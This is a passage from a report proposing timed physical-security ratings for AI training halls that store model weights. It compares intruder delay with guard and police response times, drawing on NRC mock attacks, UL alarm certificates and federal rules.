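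Guards can't run to every alarm, so an operator has to check a camera first. Sending a patrol to look before the main guard force sets out makes the overall response much longer, according to *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*. A guard jogging at three meters a second also needs more than five and a half minutes to cover a kilometer, so a single response time for the whole campus would mean little. An assessor should measure response time separately for each hall.

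AI halls need a lot of power and cooling, so they have many openings for cables, pipes and air. The military method requires every opening to match the rating of the wall or roof around it. An assessor who worked only from the architect's drawings could miss a duct that a contractor added later, and that duct might be the weakest element in the layer.

Contractors also make detection harder. Hardware in a large cluster fails daily, so technicians may be in the hall at any hour, and they trigger motion detectors just as an intruder would. If the staff switch the detectors off during repairs, the rating can't depend on them. The assessor should assume the busiest shift and give credit only for sensors that still work then, such as those on locked doors.

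Developers often want to use the first halls while builders are still working on the next ones. A temporary partition may separate the occupied halls from the unfinished ones, and trucks may use a gate that isn't in the final plan. A rating for the finished building would not describe the site during construction. Each hall would need its own certificate, which should lapse when builders open one of its walls.

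The Department of Defense requires that people always be able to leave freely, even where they are supposed to present a card at the exit. An emergency door that resists entry from outside therefore can't hold a thief inside. The rating should give little or no credit for delaying an intruder's escape, which matters most when the intruder is stealing computers.

### How quickly help arrives

An owner who relies on the police needs to know how quickly they arrive. *Why data from 15 cities shows police response times are taking longer* (Kaste, 2023) reports that no national program tracks response times in the United States, but some cities publish their own figures.

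A rating depends on how long the slow police responses take, and half of all calls take longer than the median, even where the median looks encouraging. City of Fort Collins' *Average Response Time to Police Priority 1 Calls* gives a median of 4 minutes 7 seconds for the second quarter of 2026. City of San Antonio's *Public Safety Dashboard Police Response Companion Report* (2025) gives a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds for emergencies from January to August 2025. City of Sparks' *Police* reports a response of 6.0 minutes to top-priority calls in Sparks, Nevada, but police there reached only 75.1 percent of those calls within their eight-minute target.

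Police response times also vary from month to month within a city. In one district of Chandler, Arizona, the monthly median ranged from 3 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes 28 seconds during 2022, according to Chandler Police Department's *Priority One Median Response Times by Month* (2025). An owner who measured response times in a fast month could promise a faster response than the police provide during the rest of the year.

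Police may not treat a break-in as urgent. Dallas puts burglary in its second priority group, for which The Dallas Express reports response times from 14 minutes in one police division to 111 in another. San Antonio's median response time for non-emergency calls is almost 17 minutes. An operator who can tell the police that armed people are inside the building will probably get a faster response than one who can report only an alarm, which is another reason to have good cameras.

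All these figures come from cities, but developers are building many training sites in remote areas. Owners there should rely on their own guards for the first response and treat the police as reinforcements.

Data center owners rarely publish how fast their guards respond. The best public indication of what the alarm industry offers is the *Central Station Burglar Alarm Description Worksheet* (2012), a form for the certification company UL that was last revised in 2007. It lists response times from five to 60 minutes, with special conditions for five and ten, so the ordinary choices start at 15 minutes. The intruder at the imaginary site needs only nine. This suggests that a standard alarm contract would be too slow for a training hall, although the times on the form are options, not measurements.

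Responders also need the legal power to stop an intruder. In the United States, the police can use force to arrest an armed intruder. Private guards get their powers mainly from state law, which usually requires a license to carry a gun on duty and generally doesn't allow deadly force merely to protect property. British private guards can't carry firearms, so an armed response there has to come from the police. A guard may therefore reach the hall in time but be able to do little more than watch and call for help. In that case, the time counted in a rating should run until the police arrive.

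### Mock attacks at nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the whole sequence of detection, delay and response. The law requires it to evaluate guard forces and report to Congress each year, which it does in the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

In the 2025 program, inspectors first walked around each plant and used a model of it to work through possible attacks. They then designed attacks to probe the plant's weaknesses, with technical support from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force carried out these attacks against the plant's guards, using simulated weapons, while a separate shift protected the plant. The NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections that year. The guards' defense was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

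These exercises are realistic, but they don't produce a rating in minutes, and each site gets only two every three years. Guards with a 70 percent chance of winning each exercise would win both about half the time. The guards also presumably know that an exercise is coming, because the owner has to staff a second shift. Passing is good evidence that the protection has no glaring weakness, but not that guards would arrive within a stated time on an ordinary night.

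The NRC is also reducing its own role. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it plans to observe a single exercise that the plant's owner conducts. A voluntary program for data centers would probably face even more pressure to let owners test themselves.

### Certificates that state a response time

UL's alarm certificates come closer to a timed rating. An alarm company applying for a certificate must choose a single response time and describe the team that will investigate. The team might be one runner without keys plus the police, or two runners with keys and no police. The certificate lasts one to five years, according to UL's *Central station burglar alarm request* (2014). The trade magazine SDM explains that to approve an alarm company for this service, UL visits its monitoring station and the properties it protects, and tests the service.

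Not every UL certificate includes a guaranteed response time. For UL's mercantile alarm service, the contract between the alarm company and the customer determines the response, according to UL's *Security Alarm Service Certification*. A data center standard that required only "a UL certificate" could therefore fail to guarantee any response time.

Companies that hold US government secrets face stricter rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* (July 2026 text). According to *NISPOM RULE Video Series #4* (Gillis and Yun, 2021), government agencies can approve these companies' alarms based on UL 2050, a standard for monitoring, investigating and servicing alarm systems. Responders must arrive within the time limit 80 percent of the time. If traffic or distance prevents this for top secret material, the agency can allow up to 30 minutes, but the alarm certificate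 must state the longer time. A company that relies mainly on the police must get their written assurance that they can arrive in time.

| Precedent | What it tests | How often | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC mock attacks | Whether guards stop a defined attacking force | Two exercises every three years | Yearly totals, and whether a plant has a serious security finding, without details |
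| UL central station certificate | Alarm equipment, monitoring and runner service | Yearly recertification of the alarm company | The certificate, if the owner shows it |
| Alarm certificate for classified work | The same kinds of service, against the government's time limits | Periodic inspections of sample sites | Mainly for the responsible agency, which can see the certificate |

A training site could have a certified alarm and LPS 1175-certified doors and still fail to stop an intruder, because neither certification involves comparing the response time with the delay.

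The 80 percent rule is also too lenient for model weights. If a site's only layer of sensors detects 95 percent of intruders and its guards arrive in time after 80 percent of alarms, the site would interrupt only 76 percent of break-ins. But the rule's limit on how often guards may arrive late is worth copying.

### What a rating statement could contain

A rating statement for a training hall could combine the military worksheet with a response time like the one on an alarm certificate. The example below is for the imaginary site's loading bay after the owner has installed a better sensor and a tested door.

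| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Protected target | Model weights on the running machines; the loss is complete when the intruder has a usable copy |
| Assumed intruder | Two people with tool set F of LPS 1175, without inside help |
| Weakest path | Fence, yard, loading bay door, racks |
| Last useful detection | The start of the attack on the bay door, which the sensor detects at least 95 percent of the time |
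| Delay after that detection | 300 seconds: 60 tested at the door and 240 estimated at the racks |
| Response | Enough guards to stop this intruder arrive within 240 seconds in at least 95 percent of cases |
| Margin | 60 seconds, or 25 percent of the response time |
| Expiry | Two years after issue, or earlier if the building, the guard contract or the routes change |

The fence doesn't count as useful detection because its sensor misses half of all intruders. The margin is the military's 25 percent, although the military measures it from the longest possible response time rather than from a time that guards meet in 95 percent of cases. The two-year expiry is only an example, but a five-year certificate would be too long for a site that is still growing.

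A site that just met both 95 percent figures would interrupt about 90 percent of these intruders, even if the delay figures were exactly right. The owner could improve on this with a second reliable sensor farther out.

The assessor needs enough drills to support the response figure. If guards meet the limit with probability *p*, the chance that they meet it in *n* independent drills in a row is *p*ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true probability is at least *p*, the assessor needs *p*ⁿ to be 0.05 or less. That takes 14 drills without a failure for a probability of 80 percent, 29 for 90 percent and 59 for 95 percent.

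Fifty-nine drills a year is slightly more than one a week, which a permanent guard force could manage. Responses to real alarms could count too. The Code of Federal Regulations already requires companies to record when each alarm came in, when responders set out and when they arrived, and to keep those records for 12 months. An assessor could use similar records to check whether guards respond more slowly on an ordinary night than in a drill they expected.

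### Ways into existing standards

In *Standards for the Physical Protection of National Resources and Facilities*, a study for the federal government, Dikkers (1991) judged that private companies could adapt the Army engineers' security design process for their buildings. He recommended national voluntary standards based on that process and at least $200,000 a year to draft the most urgent ones. There are at least four ways to add a timed rating for data centers today.

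| Route | What would change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row in ANSI/TIA-942 | The rating tables would list a tested delay for doors and walls | Auditors already use the tables worldwide | It would not cover the guards |
| A NIST overlay | Owners would enter a barrier delay and an arrival time in the physical controls | It covers both delay and response | Private developers can ignore it |
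| A rule for European protection classes | The comparison of delay and response would become a requirement | The standard already grades individual rooms | It has no agreed way to calculate the delay |
| A confidential certificate | A specialist would assess the whole rating statement | Work could start without a standards committee | Assessors might use different methods |

Adding the row to ANSI/TIA-942 is the simplest change, and the committee could make it in the planned AI addendum. The committee could require rated doors only at the higher levels, so that small data centers wouldn't have to pay for them. But a customer might take a row headed "delay" as a promise that guards would arrive in time.

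The European route would extend TÜV NORD's Level 3 rule on arrival times to every site. But the public enquiry on CENELEC's draft has closed, so the change may have to wait for another edition.

An overlay and a confidential certificate would work best together. The overlay could require the rating statement and specify how to calculate it, so that assessors don't invent their own methods. A government buying AI services could then demand the certificate without seeing the floor plan. An assessor whom the owner chooses and pays still has a reason to rate the site generously. The customer could reduce this problem by choosing the assessor, or by picking the routes and times for some drills.

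### Precision, gaming, secrecy and cost

The figure of 300 seconds is less exact than it sounds. In the example, the tested door provides only 60 of those seconds, and the rest is an estimate of how long the intruder would work at the racks. If the assessor estimated two minutes instead of four, the total would drop to 180 seconds and the site would fail. A certificate that recorded only a pass or a fail would still depend on that estimate. Until someone tests how long the work at the racks takes, a cautious standard would count only the delay from the barriers and require the guards to arrive before the intruder reached the machines.

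Owners might also improve only what the assessment tests, by strengthening the one door the assessor attacks on paper or putting extra guards on duty for the drills. Surprise drills on different shifts would help, and so would an assessor who looked for new routes at each renewal instead of rechecking the old one. The NRC designs its attacks for each plant partly to find weaknesses in that plant's defenses. An owner could still prepare only for the assumed intruder, so the statement has to define that intruder clearly.

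A full rating statement would be valuable to a thief because it would describe the weakest path and how long the guards take to respond. A reasonable solution, based on the NRC's practice, is a public version that states the assumed intruder, the protected target, the result and the expiry date, while only the owner, the assessor and a few customers or officials see the path and the times. The confidential version would need protection, and every extra reader would increase the risk of a leak. But an owner is better off knowing about a weak loading bay, since an intruder might find it without reading the statement.

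Cost is a serious obstacle for buildings already in use. The Department of Defense says that stopping intruders before they reach an asset may be very expensive, because it takes early detection, long delay and a fast response. Owners can upgrade part of a site instead of rebuilding all of it, though, and the department advises designers to start with the layers closest to the asset, because they are smaller and usually more efficient to upgrade.

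In the example, replacing the one-minute bay door with a three-minute one would raise the delay to 420 seconds. The guards could then take up to 336 seconds to respond, instead of 240, and still leave a 25 percent margin. The owner could compare the price of the door with the cost of a closer guard post, which needs staff around the clock. At a new site, the owner could do this before pouring the concrete.
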